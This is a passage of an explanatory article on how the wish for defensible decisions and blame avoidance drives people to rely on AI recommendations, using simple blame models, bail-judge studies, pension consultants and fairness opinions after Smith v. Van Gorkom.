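# Defensibility and blame-shifting as reasons for handing decisions to AI

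## What makes a decision defensible, and to whom

Most people who make decisions for an organization have to answer to someone for them. A purchasing manager answers to a director, a minister to voters and the press, a doctor to patients and occasionally to a court. A decision is defensible if the people they answer to will accept it as reasonable even if it turns out badly. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have long studied how wanting to make defensible decisions affects what people choose. This research now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because a manager who follows an AI system's recommendation may find the choice easier to defend than a personal judgment, whether or not the recommendation was good.

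A manager might have to choose between two suppliers of payroll software that bid the same price. After looking closely at both, the manager thinks a little-known firm has a 90 per cent chance of delivering on time and the market leader 80 per cent, but picks the market leader. The director will put a failure by the market leader down to bad luck, since everybody buys from that firm, but will want to know why the manager took the chance if the little-known firm fails.

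This invented case illustrates the terms. The manager is the decision-maker, the person who must choose and whom others can blame for the choice. The director is the audience, which in other cases may be a board, an electorate, a court or a newspaper. A better decision is one with a higher chance of a good outcome for the organization or the people affected, which here means choosing the little-known firm. A defensive decision is one in which the decision-maker chooses an option they believe is worse for the organization because it protects them, as the manager did by choosing the market leader. The decision is defensive only if the manager holds that belief. A manager who sincerely rated the market leader higher would have made an ordinary decision, perhaps a mistaken one, and an outsider could not tell the two apart.

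Suppose the manager had also bought an industry ranking with the market leader at the top. The ranking is a decision aid, meaning any outside source of a judgment, such as an adviser, a score, a model or an AI system. Cover is the reduction in blame for an error when the decision followed a recognized decision aid. Blame-shifting means moving the blame to another person, firm or system, as when the manager tells the director that the ranking was wrong. The manager can have cover without blame-shifting, since the director may conclude that nobody was at fault.

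A defensible decision can also be a good one. The market leader probably reached that position partly by delivering, and a director who cannot inspect every bid has good reason to trust a track record. But the most defensible choice can differ from the best one when the decision-maker knows something the audience cannot check, or when the people judging the decision are not the people affected by it. The employees whose wages arrive late, for example, had no say in judging the manager. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) ran a simulated copy meeting with working staff of several advertising agencies and found that accountability could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

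### Judging by results and judging by procedure

Psychologists use "accountability" for the expectation that one may have to justify one's views or actions to others. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), the standard review, found that this expectation can reduce errors of judgment, have no effect on them or make them worse. Careful, self-critical thinking is most likely when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to an audience whose views they do not know. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

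The explanation assumes that people want approval and want to save effort. From this, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger derived three responses in *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989). People who know what the audience thinks, and have not yet committed themselves, shift towards the audience's view, which is safe and takes little effort. People who don't know what the audience thinks try to anticipate objections, and so consider more sides of the question. People who have committed themselves put their effort into justifying what they did. The purchasing manager is in the first position and knows well which firm the director would find unremarkable.

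Defensibility also depends on whether the audience judges a decision by its results (outcome accountability) or by how it was reached (process accountability). In the experiments that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed, process accountability tended to produce better judgments. In one, people who had to explain their procedure put less additional money into a failing project than people who answered for the result. In another, people accountable for their procedure gave probability estimates that matched the facts more closely. A common explanation is that people fear being judged by results because bad luck can ruin a sound decision, whereas they feel safe being judged by procedure as long as they work properly.

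That advantage now looks fragile. *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's doctoral thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, reports a series of new comparisons in which the differences were small, variable and as likely to favour outcome accountability as process accountability. It also notes that other researchers tried and failed to repeat the failing-project result, even with stronger manipulations.

For the purchasing manager, though, a different objection matters more. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, noted that participants in most of these experiments had to think hard because they did not know which procedures their evaluators would consider good. Employees usually can guess, because their organization has rules, customary methods and a view of what a competent person does. Patil and colleagues argue that process accountability may then reward conformity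 to accepted practice, even when that practice is defective. If an organization comes to regard consulting the system as the mark of a careful decision, an employee can satisfy evaluators by consulting it and following its advice, whether or not the system is accurate.

Judging people by results does not reliably stop them from choosing what is easiest to defend. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), a chapter on how to hold intelligence analysts to account, presents the case against judging people by procedures and the case against judging them by results. Procedures can harden into rituals meant to deflect awkward questions. Judging by results encourages manipulation. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose on the previous year, shifted the timing of shipments to produce the rise. Judging by results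 also encourages herding, in which fund managers make their choices easier to defend by staying close to one another's positions, on the theory that nobody can fire all of them.

### How often managers decide defensively

The best-known figures on defensive decisions come from a survey of 950 managers across six levels of hierarchy in a large German public administration, reported in *C. Y. A.* (short for "cover your ass") by Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018). Each manager read a short definition of a defensive decision and said how many of their ten most important decisions of the past twelve months "had a defensive component". The average was 2.5. Eighty per cent reported at least one, and 17 per cent said at least half of their ten were defensive.

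Artinger and colleagues consider this a conservative estimate, because people under-report behaviour that reflects badly on them and because superiors were responsible for passing the invitation to their subordinates, so one with something to fear could have failed to do so. But the estimate may also be too high. The definition told respondents that such choices are frequent, which makes them easier to admit and perhaps easier to imagine. A decision with "a defensive component" is also a broader category than one in which the manager knowingly took the second-best option. The 2.5 is better read as a sign that self-protection is common than as a measure of how many decisions it made worse.

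Of the 298 usable examples that managers supplied, 35 per cent concerned avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, such as keeping a senior manager whom the respondent expected to damage the team. Another 19 per cent concerned giving in to superiors. One respondent, under pressure from above, chose an internal applicant over a better-qualified outside one. Another respondent kept a bad external IT supplier. The researchers attributed this to lack of motivation because the manager had not tried to find an alternative, though the case resembles the payroll one. Few of these managers were using a decision aid to protect themselves. The survey shows that managers want protection, but not how much of it an adviser or an AI system could provide. A ranking, for example, does not prevent a quarrel with a colleague, though it might help a manager win one.

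The audience's reaction to failure seems to matter. Managers reported fewer defensive decisions where their team treated errors as something to learn from rather than as a reason to find the culprit (a correlation of −0.31). Elected politicians directly influenced the work of a third of respondents, who reported no more defensive decisions than the rest. These findings are correlations within one questionnaire. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) added a scenario experiment with 315 managers, and found that defensive choices rose when team members feared admitting mistakes and the leader also lacked authenticity. The paper's first estimate of the value of the lost opportunities is 10.8 per cent of the organization's annual revenue.

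A defensive decision can be a risky one. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer give the example of an investment manager before the 2008 financial crisis who thinks an asset is overvalued but buys it because everyone else is buying. The purchase is riskier for the firm but safer for the manager. The researchers recommend judging managers by the quality of their process, since no manager controls the result. That is fair to the manager, but it only helps if the audience can tell a good process from a familiar one, which is the difficulty Patil and colleagues raised.

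### Blame avoidance and accountability sinks

John Maynard Keynes wrote in *The General Theory* (1936) that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". He was describing professional investors who answer to committees and boards, and who look rash if they depart from the crowd and lose. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians often care more about escaping blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) sorted the techniques officials use to avoid blame into three groups: arguing about what happened, arranging for someone else to be responsible, and choosing policies and procedures that expose them least. Following a fixed protocol instead of using discretion belongs to the last group, and following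 an AI recommendation also fits there.

Lawyers and economists have described how defensive decisions can harm the public. In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis study officials who avoid useful decisions, or make different ones, because they fear personal loss. In *Over-Accountability*, Gersen and Stephenson examine how answering to an audience can itself distort what officials do. The newest research concerns arrangements in which, unlike in this earlier work, there is no official to blame.

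Davies (2024), in *The Unaccountability Machine*, calls such an arrangement an accountability sink because it leaves no person answerable for a decision. In one of his cases, from April 1999, 440 ground squirrels arrived at Schiphol Airport near Amsterdam without import papers. The airline KLM could not send them on, nobody managed to send them back, and airport staff put them into an industrial shredder. According to the extracts in 250bpm's *Accountability sinks*, the order came from a government department, and KLM said afterwards that its employees had acted "formally correctly". The department had apparently expected the rule to work mainly as a threat, and the staff who carried out the order had no evident authority to refuse.

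Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes Davies's condition for a sink, that the arrangement "has to break a link". It must prevent the response of the person affected from changing how the system operates, and complexity alone does not do this. An airline passenger who loses a seat can shout at the gate attendant, but the attendant cannot change the decision or pass the complaint to anyone who can. Davies calls it the fundamental law of accountability that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. The condition also works as a test for AI. If a bank's system refuses a loan and the applicant can reach an employee with the power and time to reverse the refusal, the link is intact, however opaque the system. If the employee can only read out the result, the system is a sink, even though the applicant can speak to a person.

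A Working Library regards AI as an expansion of an old service, since companies and governments were good at building accountability sinks long before they had algorithms. Shielding people from blame is sometimes wise. 250bpm describes an air traffic controller who cleared a jet to land on an occupied runway at Los Angeles in 1991. The collision killed 35 people. She immediately told supervisors what had probably happened. Nobody punished her, and investigators could look beyond her actions to faults in how the tower worked. Unlike in the shredder case, protecting the person involved kept information flowing back into the system.

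### From advice to handover

How much protection an AI system can offer depends on how much of the decision people leave to it. Suppose the payroll manager has one. At the lowest degree of reliance, it only supplies information, such as delivery records, prices and complaints about both bidders. The manager weighs this information and must explain whichever choice they make. At the next degree, it recommends a bidder, and disagreeing takes more explaining than agreeing. At the third, its choice is the default, and the order goes to the top-ranked firm unless the manager overrides the recommendation. Overriding it usually means filing a reason, so only disagreement is recorded under the manager's name.

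The last degree is full handover, in which the company lets the system make a whole class of decisions, such as all purchases below a certain sum. The manager then has no individual choice to defend, and the audience can only ask who introduced the system. A person may still formally sign off on the decisions, so the organization chart is a poor guide to which degree applies. A default that nobody ever feels able to override is a handover in practice. But a low override rate does not prove that this has happened, since people also stop overriding a system that is usually right.

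A 1979 IBM training manual, quoted in *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), stated that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. The same fact could make computers attractive to a decision-maker worried about blame. But handing over the decision could also backfire, because an audience that cannot blame the machine may blame the nearest human.

The claim that defensibility drives people to hand decisions to AI has a weak form and a strong one. In the weak form, defensibility speeds adoption. Managers and officials would eventually adopt good systems for their accuracy, but they do so sooner, or for more kinds of decision, because the systems also protect them from blame. This protection would offset some of the delay caused by algorithm aversion, the reluctance to rely on an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it does better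 than people.

In the strong form of the claim, defensibility alone is enough for adoption. Decision-makers would hand decisions to a system that judged no better than they do, and perhaps to one that judged somewhat worse, as long as their audience accepted it as reasonable to follow. Organizations' use of mediocre systems is not enough to establish this, because a mediocre system may still be cheaper or faster than a person. Evidence for the strong form would have to come from cases in which cost and speed do not explain the choice and the decision-maker had no reason to expect better decisions.

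## How cover for errors changes what a decision-maker chooses

Whether cover alone could bring an AI system into use depends on how much blame the system removes and how much a decision-maker risks by disagreeing with it. In a simple model with invented numbers, a manager approves invoices, each either genuine or fraudulent, and wants only to minimize expected blame. The manager gets no blame for a right choice. Without a decision aid, a wrong choice brings 100 units of blame. With an AI system that classifies invoices, a wrong choice brings 60 units if the manager followed the system and 150 if the manager overrode it. The drop from 100 to 60 is the cover. Blame rises to 150 after an override because the manager ignored a warning that is now on file.

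### The override rule

When the manager and the system disagree about an invoice, exactly one of them is right. Let q be the chance that it is the manager, after allowing for the fact that the system disagrees. Following the system then leads to an error with probability q, at an expected cost of 60q. Overriding it leads to an error with probability 1 − q, at an expected cost of 150(1 − q). Overriding is cheaper only if

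q > 150 / (150 + 60) ≈ 0.71.

A manager who is 70 per cent sure that the machine is wrong still follows it, because the manager loses 42 units on average by following it and 45 by overriding it. Over a hundred such invoices, the company gets about 70 errors instead of the 30 it would get if the manager overrode the machine. The company would want an override whenever q, the probability that the machine is wrong, is above 0.5, so following the machine is a defensive decision when q is between 0.5 and 0.71.

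The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two penalties, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. The idea that people rely on AI more when others are watching therefore holds only if the manager cares about something besides blame. Suppose every error also brings the manager 100 units of regret, whether they followed or overrode the AI. The total penalty for an error is then 160 after following and 250 after overriding, and the threshold falls to 0.61. If the director doubles the blame, the threshold rises to about 0.65, and it approaches 0.71 as blame becomes much larger than regret.

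In the model, the manager also gets no credit for a successful override. If each one earned 90 units of credit, the threshold would return to 0.5 and the manager would decide as the company wants. Weaver observed that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, which is a reason to expect less credit than that, at least in politics.

In the rule, q is the manager's true chance of being right, which people can misjudge badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail judges, found that 90 per cent of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. If a manager feels 70 per cent sure but is right only 40 per cent of the time, fear of blame prevents errors by keeping them from overriding the algorithm. The fear does harm when it deters the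 minority whose doubts are well founded.

### The handover rule

The manager would be handing over a whole class of decisions, so they compare error rates. Their expected loss per decision is 100 units times their own error rate if they decide alone, and 60 units times the system's error rate if they hand over. The manager therefore gains from handing over as long as the system's error rate is less than 100/60, or about 1.67, times their own.

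A manager who errs on 9 per cent of invoices will therefore accept a system that errs on up to 15 per cent. Over 1,000 invoices, the manager's 90 errors at 100 units each and the system's 150 errors at 60 units each both total 9,000 units. The company could end up with as many as 60 more errors without the manager being worse off.

The penalty of 100 for an error applies at a company with no system. Once the system is running, a manager who disagrees with it and is wrong faces a penalty of 150. This makes independent judgment riskier for the manager, so even one who would never have asked for the system can end up following it.

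Now suppose the director regards reliance on a machine as shirking, so that an error after following it costs the manager 130 units. The manager will accept only a system whose error rate is below 100/130 of their own, which is 6.9 per cent for someone who errs 9 per cent of the time. They will refuse a system that errs on 8 per cent of invoices, even though it is more accurate than they are, because its 80 errors per 1,000 invoices would cost them 10,400 units, against 9,000 for their own errors. An observer might call this algorithm aversion, but the manager has nothing against algorithms and knows that this one is more accurate. The override threshold also falls to 0.54, so if the company bought the system despite the manager's resistance, the manager would use it almost as someone concerned only with accuracy would.

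A wish to avoid blame can speed up the handover of decisions to AI or block it, depending on whether the audience blames people less for following the machine than for deciding alone. Experiments are needed to show which pattern is more common.

### When a recommendation becomes the safe default

The override half of this model is a special case of the model in McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, in which a decision-maker chooses between a safe and a risky action after an algorithm recommends one. Their main example is a judge setting bail, for whom detention is the safe action and release the risky one. The judge and the algorithm's designer agree on how bad each kind of error is, but each side has information the other lacks. The judge hears the defendant answer questions in court, and the algorithm draws on the records of many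 past defendants. The judge correctly understands what a recommendation implies about the risk.

The crucial assumption is that the judge suffers an extra personal loss, Δ, only when the judge goes against the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. Let c₁ be the loss from detaining someone who would have caused no trouble, and c₂ the loss from releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear. Without Δ, the judge releases a defendant if the probability of a bad outcome is at most c₁/(c₁ + c₂). If the algorithm recommends detention, Δ lowers this limit to c₁/(c₁ + c₂ + Δ). With the invoice numbers, where c₁ and c₂ are both 60 and Δ is 90, the limit falls from 50 per cent to 29 per cent. The judge then needs to be 71 per cent sure that release is right, as in the earlier override rule.

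A recommendation therefore usefully changes what the judge believes about the risk, but it also changes how much risk the judge will accept, and this second effect causes private information to be lost. Suppose the judge sees the recommendation, listens to the defendant and puts the risk at 35 per cent. On the numbers above, the judge would have released this defendant if only accuracy mattered, but now detains them. The judge would make the same decision about a defendant who gave no reason for doubt, so what the judge learned in court has no effect.

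McLaughlin and Spiess proved that decision-makers follow recommendations more as the extra loss grows, and that the designer's expected loss rises with it. In the limit, the decision-maker goes against the recommendation only when certain. The distortion tends to be larger in hard cases, where an error is likely whatever the decision-maker does. If the algorithm has much less information than the decision-maker, giving a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than giving none, which could not happen if the recommendation only provided information.

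They offer two possible reasons for the extra loss, one of which is institutional. A doctor accused of malpractice has to show that the treatment followed accepted practice, and a hiring manager can explain a disappointing recruit more easily if the pre-employment test was favourable. These pressures are probably lopsided, because a doctor who orders a needless test against advice risks little, and nobody finds out how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. If so, cover pushes people towards detention, testing and rejection more strongly than towards their opposites.

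The other reason applies even if nobody else learns of the decision. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and they may treat a bad outcome as a loss if following the recommendation would have avoided it. Someone who weights losses two and a half times as heavily as gains would make the same choices as the invoice manager. Finding that people follow recommendations too readily is therefore weak evidence that they fear blame.

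The model penalizes overriding the algorithm but gives no discount for following it. It can therefore explain why a judge defers too much to an algorithm that is already installed, but it would need that discount, the drop from 100 to 60, to explain why a judge would want one installed for protection.

### Recommending less often

McLaughlin and Spiess propose changing the algorithm's recommendations. If judges are too reluctant to go against a recommendation to detain, the designer should have the algorithm recommend detention less often than it would if it were deciding alone. The designer can also add a "don't know" answer for uncertain cases, so that the judge decides without a penalty attached to either option and makes full use of what they heard in court. If "don't know" carries no penalty, the designer can always set the recommendations so that decisions are at least as good as the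 judge or the algorithm would make alone. Where the algorithm reports a risk score and people treat it as a recommendation, the designer can withhold a range of middle scores. In one of their worked examples, the gain from freer judgment outweighs the lost information, provided the withheld range is narrow.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) reports an online experiment in which participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions and the researchers randomly varied which algorithm advised them. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people would follow its advice selectively, when they were unsure themselves. They did better than people without help and better than any algorithm alone. The experiment did not vary how much blame participants faced for errors, so it supports designing recommendations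 this way but does not show that fear of blame causes the problem this design addresses.

A decision-maker who wants cover has reason to dislike this remedy. If an invoice is marked "don't know", the manager again bears 100 units for an error. A system that always gives an answer protects the manager even when that answer is close to a guess. An organization that lets its managers choose the system should not expect them to choose one that sometimes answers "don't know".

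### Choosing what others already believe

Economists had a theory of defensible choices long before anyone applied it to algorithms. In career-concern models, managers care about their reputation in the labour market or the stock market. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that such managers may rationally copy one another's investments and ignore substantial information of their own, even though this is wasteful for society.

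In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest, and neither knows whether they are able. The market revises its opinion of each manager based on both choices and how the investment turns out. The model assumes that able managers tend to see the same evidence, while the others see unrelated noise, so agreement is a sign of ability. Because some of what happens is unpredictable, two able managers can both be wrong. A manager who makes a mistake therefore looks better if the other manager makes the same one. Moreno de Barreda (2011) calls this effect "share the blame" in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*.

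Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that copying does not need this assumption. For example, suppose everyone gives an investment a 55 per cent chance of success, and a typical manager's private analysis is right 60 per cent of the time. The first manager gets a favourable analysis and invests, which raises everyone's estimate to about 65 per cent. The second manager gets an unfavourable analysis, which brings that manager's own estimate back to 55 per cent. If success earns 100 and failure loses 130, the investment now has an expected loss of 3.5, so the second manager should decline. But the second manager invests, because the market judges ability by whether a manager's apparent view matched the outcome, and success is still more likely than failure.

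The first manager could easily be an AI system. Its public recommendation shifts what everybody expects, so a person who acted on contrary evidence would risk their reputation on a choice that now looks probably wrong.

*When Managers Cover Their Posteriors* (Brandenburger and Polak, 1996) models managers who care about the current share price and know which decision investors already favour. They make that decision even when their own superior information points the other way. No firm has to act first for this to happen, and investors' bias can persist however many well-informed firms face a similar decision. The paper finds that firms chasing the share price use information strictly less efficiently than profit-maximizing firms that herd.

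Neither model involves blame-shifting. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, the market infers the second manager's ability from the choice and the outcome together, and this inference protects the manager. The second manager cannot tell the board that the first was responsible. In Brandenburger and Polak's model, the reward is the current share price, so it can come before anyone knows whether the choice was an error.

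The difference affects what kind of AI system would be useful. A manager who wants to shift blame needs a system that the audience accepts as the author of the decision, though the recommendation itself can be quite unusual. One who wants to please the market needs a conventional recommendation, unless the audience trusts the system enough to change its mind. A well-known system that recommends what most people expected would suit both managers.

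Another career-concern model, from Weitzner's *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024), points the opposite way. It assumes that skilled workers forecast better than the algorithm, unskilled workers forecast worse, and all of them know how skilled they are. It would be efficient for the unskilled to follow the algorithm every time. But if they did, only skilled workers would override it, so an override would prove skill and everyone would want to override. In equilibrium, therefore, the unskilled sometimes override an algorithm they know is better than they are. They do this more when the algorithm is less certain, partly because an override is then less likely to be wrong. In the invoice model's terms, Weitzner's workers earn credit for overriding, which can outweigh the blame for being wrong. Cover should matter most where the audience already takes the decision-maker's competence for granted,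 or cares more about avoiding a scandal than about finding talent.

### Three predictions that separate cover from accuracy

A manager who adopts an accurate and defensible system reveals nothing about which quality mattered. The two explanations come apart in three places.

If decision-makers value cover for their errors, they should rely on a decision aid more when voters or superiors are watching, which someone who cares only about accuracy has no reason to do. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found this pattern among bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. The judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards.

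Scrutiny can also reduce reliance on AI. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelance workers to categorize images with AI recommendations. An evaluator's ratings helped decide who would be invited back at double pay. When the evaluator saw only accuracy, workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 per cent of cases. When the evaluator could also see how often they switched, the rate fell to 26.2 per cent, and accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent. Workers who later rated one another treated three additional switches as slightly worse than one wrong answer. The effect did not depend on money. In a companion experiment, Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, told participants only that a researcher would go over their AI use in a short video call, and use fell by 10 per cent.

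Relying on the machine counted against these workers even when the answer was right, a penalty that the invoice model leaves out. Adding a flat penalty of 30 units each time the invoice manager follows the system would lower the override threshold from 0.71 to 0.57. The workers were also trying to show that they were good at the job, and nobody was trying to assign blame for a particular error. The prediction therefore needs a condition. Use should rise when the audience examines errors more closely and regards following the aid as proper conduct, but it may fall if the audience examines the reliance itself more closely.

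If officials want cover, a recommendation can also change their choices even when it adds no information. Suppose two groups of officials see the same risk score and know the cut-off above which the system recommends refusal, but only one group sees the word "refuse" on the screen. Officials learn nothing new from the word, but those who want cover can now cite a recommendation, and they risk more by disagreeing with it. Research on bail in Kentucky has tried to isolate the effect of recommendations in this way. If the two groups chose differently, the desire to be accurate could not be the whole explanation, but the difference could still come from private loss aversion or the convenience of a ready-made answer. To separate these explanations from cover, a researcher would also have to vary whether an audience can see the recommendation.

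The remaining prediction is that people will keep using an aid even if it doesn't improve their decisions. Those who adopted it for its accuracy should drop it, or use it less, once they learn that their decisions are no better, but those who adopted it for cover have no such reason, since the handover rule lets them tolerate a system that is worse than they are. The test works only if people learn the results. A bank that refuses every applicant its system marks as risky never finds out which of them would have repaid, and may keep a poor system because it sincerely believes the system works. Among the judges Angelova and colleagues studied, the surge in compliance before elections brought little change in misconduct by defendants awaiting trial.

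## Consultants, fairness opinions and other hired advice

Hiring advisers usually costs money and slows decisions. If organizations keep paying for advice that does not improve their decisions, they are unlikely to be doing so to save money or time. Hired advice is therefore a good place to look for evidence of the strong form of the claim, that defensibility alone is enough. The three predictions about algorithms also apply to advisers: clients who want protection from blame should rely on advice more under scrutiny, follow it even when it tells them nothing new, and keep buying it after learning that it does not help.

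### Pension funds and the people who pick their managers

A company that promises its employees fixed pensions must make up any shortfall in its pension fund and can usually keep a surplus, so it gains from good returns. Someone in the treasurer's office, who answers to senior management, normally decides where to invest the money. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The Structure and Performance of the Money Management Industry*, argued that this arrangement distorts the choice. An index fund, which holds the shares in a market index, would leave the treasurer's staff with little to do. Managing the money themselves would make them responsible for poor results. So they hire outside managers with wide discretion to pick shares, which gives the office "an extra layer of people to blame", and reduce their own risk further by hiring consultants to pick the managers.

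This protection seems to have cost the companies money. Lakonishok and colleagues followed 769 pension funds invested in shares from 1983 to 1989. The average fund earned 17.7 per cent a year before fees, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, returned 19.0 per cent. Large funds did worse than small ones, and fees took roughly another half a percentage point. Lack of skill alone cannot explain the gap, because managers picking shares at random would on average have matched the index before trading costs. The researchers suggest that managers traded too much, or that they favoured admired companies such as Merck and Wal-Mart, whose shares were easy to justify to a client but already overpriced. They left the second idea for later research.

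Two economists whose comments appeared with the paper were less sure that self-protection explained the result. George Perry pointed out that seven years is a short record, and that the growing popularity of index funds may have raised the prices of shares in the index. He also thought a trusted manager could be worth the fee by persuading a client not to abandon shares after the crash of October 1987. Oliver Hart suggested that many companies might not yet have learned that trying to beat the market is a poor strategy. The 200 largest pension plans raised the indexed part of their assets from 2.5 per cent in 1980 to 14.4 per cent in 1990, though with no clear trend after 1987. This suggests that some clients cared about returns, although indexing also spares a treasurer from explaining why the managers did badly.

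Better evidence on the consultants came two decades later, in Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez's *Picking winners?* (2013), which used annual surveys from 1999 to 2011 of consultants with about 90 per cent of the market. When a third of the consultants started recommending an American share fund, it grew by about 10 per cent, or $0.8 billion, within a year. Yet the recommended funds did no better than the rest. Counting each fund equally, they earned about 1 per cent a year less, apparently because they were larger and large funds tend to do worse. The version published in 2016 also found no evidence that the recommendations add value, according to CFA Institute's *Picking Winners* (2017). The study does not assess consultants' advice on how to divide money between shares, bonds and other assets.

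Jenkinson and colleagues give three possible reasons why clients pay for these recommendations. Clients may value the confidence that comes from a trusted adviser, they may want protection from blame if the manager they choose does badly, or they may wrongly believe that the recommendations work. The last reason is quite plausible, because clients cannot easily check. Consultants demand full performance records from fund managers but do not publish their own past recommendations, so a client cannot compare the funds a consultant recommended with those it passed over. The fact that clients keep paying is therefore weak evidence that they want protection from blame.

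Two other studies that Jenkinson and colleagues cite suggest more directly that pension plans use consultants to protect themselves from blame. Goyal and Wahal found that the plans most sensitive to bad headlines were the most likely to use consultants. They estimated that 82 per cent of American public plans did so, against 50 per cent of corporate ones. This fits the prediction that scrutiny increases reliance, though public plans may also have fewer investment specialists of their own. Jones and Martinez concluded that plan sponsors ignore their own expectations of how managers will perform and follow the consultants instead. Those expectations should already reflect whatever the sponsors learned from the consultants. If they do, the recommendations influence sponsors for some reason besides the information they provide, as we would expect if sponsors wanted protection from blame.

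The law also creates some of the demand for consultants. British pension trustees must obtain and consider written advice from someone they reasonably believe to be qualified before they invest. Hiring a consultant to comply is not evidence that a trustee wants protection from blame, although the same rule makes it awkward to reject the advice afterwards.

### Fairness opinions after *Van Gorkom*

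When a company agrees to a takeover, its board usually pays an investment bank or valuation firm for a fairness opinion, a letter stating whether the price is financially fair to shareholders. A price can be fair in this sense without being the best available. Demand for these letters stems in large part from the Delaware Supreme Court's 1985 ruling in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*.

In September 1980 Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, offered to sell it to the takeover specialist Jay Pritzker for $55 a share. He had based the price on what a buyer could finance, without asking what the company was worth. A week later he called a board meeting at a day's notice and explained the deal in a twenty-minute talk. The merger agreement arrived too late for the directors to study it, but they approved the sale. Van Gorkom had not invited the company's investment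 bank or asked to see a new study by his finance chief, who thought the price was too low.

The price was about 48 per cent above the previous day's market price, and the outside directors included four chief executives and a former dean of the University of Chicago's business school. But the court ruled that the board had not made an informed decision, and it ordered judgment against the directors personally. The court was judging how the directors had decided, and a board can easily produce a letter from a bank as proof that it informed itself. The company's lawyer had told the directors, correctly, that the law did not require such a letter. Since the ruling, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations* (2019), people in the field have considered it "effectively mandatory" for the board of a company facing a takeover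 to get one. Sellers of these letters advertise the protection. Marshall & Stevens' *Strategic Importance of Fairness Opinions* (2025), a valuation firm's sales paper, lists a lower risk of shareholder lawsuits among the benefits, along with help in negotiations.

The effect of a fairness opinion depended on which side of the deal obtained it. *Are fairness opinions fair?* (Kisgen, Qian and Song, 2009) studied American mergers from 1994 to 2003, in which 80 per cent of the companies being bought (the targets) and 37 per cent of the buyers obtained an opinion. A target's opinion had no effect on the deal's outcome. Buyers with an opinion paid a smaller premium over the market price, and a smaller one still if they had several advisers. But their share price did 2.3 per cent worse around the announcement than that of buyers without an opinion, and the gap was wider when the premium was high.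 Kisgen and colleagues take this as a sign that investors distrusted these deals.

Investors could have been right to distrust deals that came with fairness opinions, even if the opinions themselves did no harm. A board that doubts its own deal has the most reason to want an opinion, so bad deals may be more likely to have one. Liu (2015), in *Essays on Mergers and Acquisitions*, tried to correct for this in deals from 1996 to 2011 and found that the opinions did not reduce shareholders' wealth.

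There is also a good case that boards are buying expertise. Most directors sell a company once or twice in their lives, while a large investment bank values companies every week and knows what similar ones have sold for. A doctoral thesis at Purdue University, *The information content of fairness opinions in negotiated mergers*, found that banks working for the company being bought valued it correctly on average, and that their opinions contained information the market did not yet have. But buyers' banks tended to value the company well above the offer price, which made the purchase look like a bargain.

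But an accurate letter need not affect the board's decision. Critics say that the banks often justify a price the two sides have already negotiated, and the contents of the letters do seem to vary with legal risk. *Litigation Risk and Strategic M&A Valuation*, an article on the same Harvard forum, compared companies incorporated in Delaware with those incorporated elsewhere. After 2007, the valuations in fairness opinions fell for the Delaware companies relative to the others. Valuations based on forecast cash flows, for example, fell by about 5 per cent relative to the deal price. A lower valuation makes the agreed price look more generous, which helps in court. There is no other obvious reason why a company's state of incorporation would have had this effect on an honest estimate of its worth.

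A special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, is a shell that raises money from the public to merge with a private business. According to *Fairness Opinions and SPAC Reform* (2023), SPAC boards obtained fairness opinions that did not address whether the merger was fair to the public shareholders, and that relied on assumptions which often produced implausible valuations.

Of the three predictions, fairness opinions best support the one about scrutiny. After a court began to examine how boards reach their decisions, boards started buying opinions they could use to answer it. The gap between buyers and sellers also fits, since *Van Gorkom* concerned a board that was selling its company, though selling shareholders also have more at stake, which could help explain the gap. Selling boards kept buying letters that had no measurable effect on their deals, as the cover explanation also predicts,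 but the letters may have helped shareholders judge the price. The remaining prediction fails, at least for sellers, because a letter that approves an agreed price does not change anybody's choice. The board buys protection and keeps the decision, so a wish for cover can create a large market for advice without leading boards to hand over their decisions.

### Shares that a court would approve of

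Courts can also influence choices directly, with no adviser involved. An American trustee who invests money for someone else has a legal duty to be prudent. Under the prudent-man rule, which dates from an 1830 case, courts judged each investment separately, and a trustee who bought an imprudent one was personally liable. This made diversifying legally risky. A volatile share that tends to rise when the others fall can make the whole portfolio safer, but if it lost money, the trustee had to defend it without reference to the rest of the portfolio.

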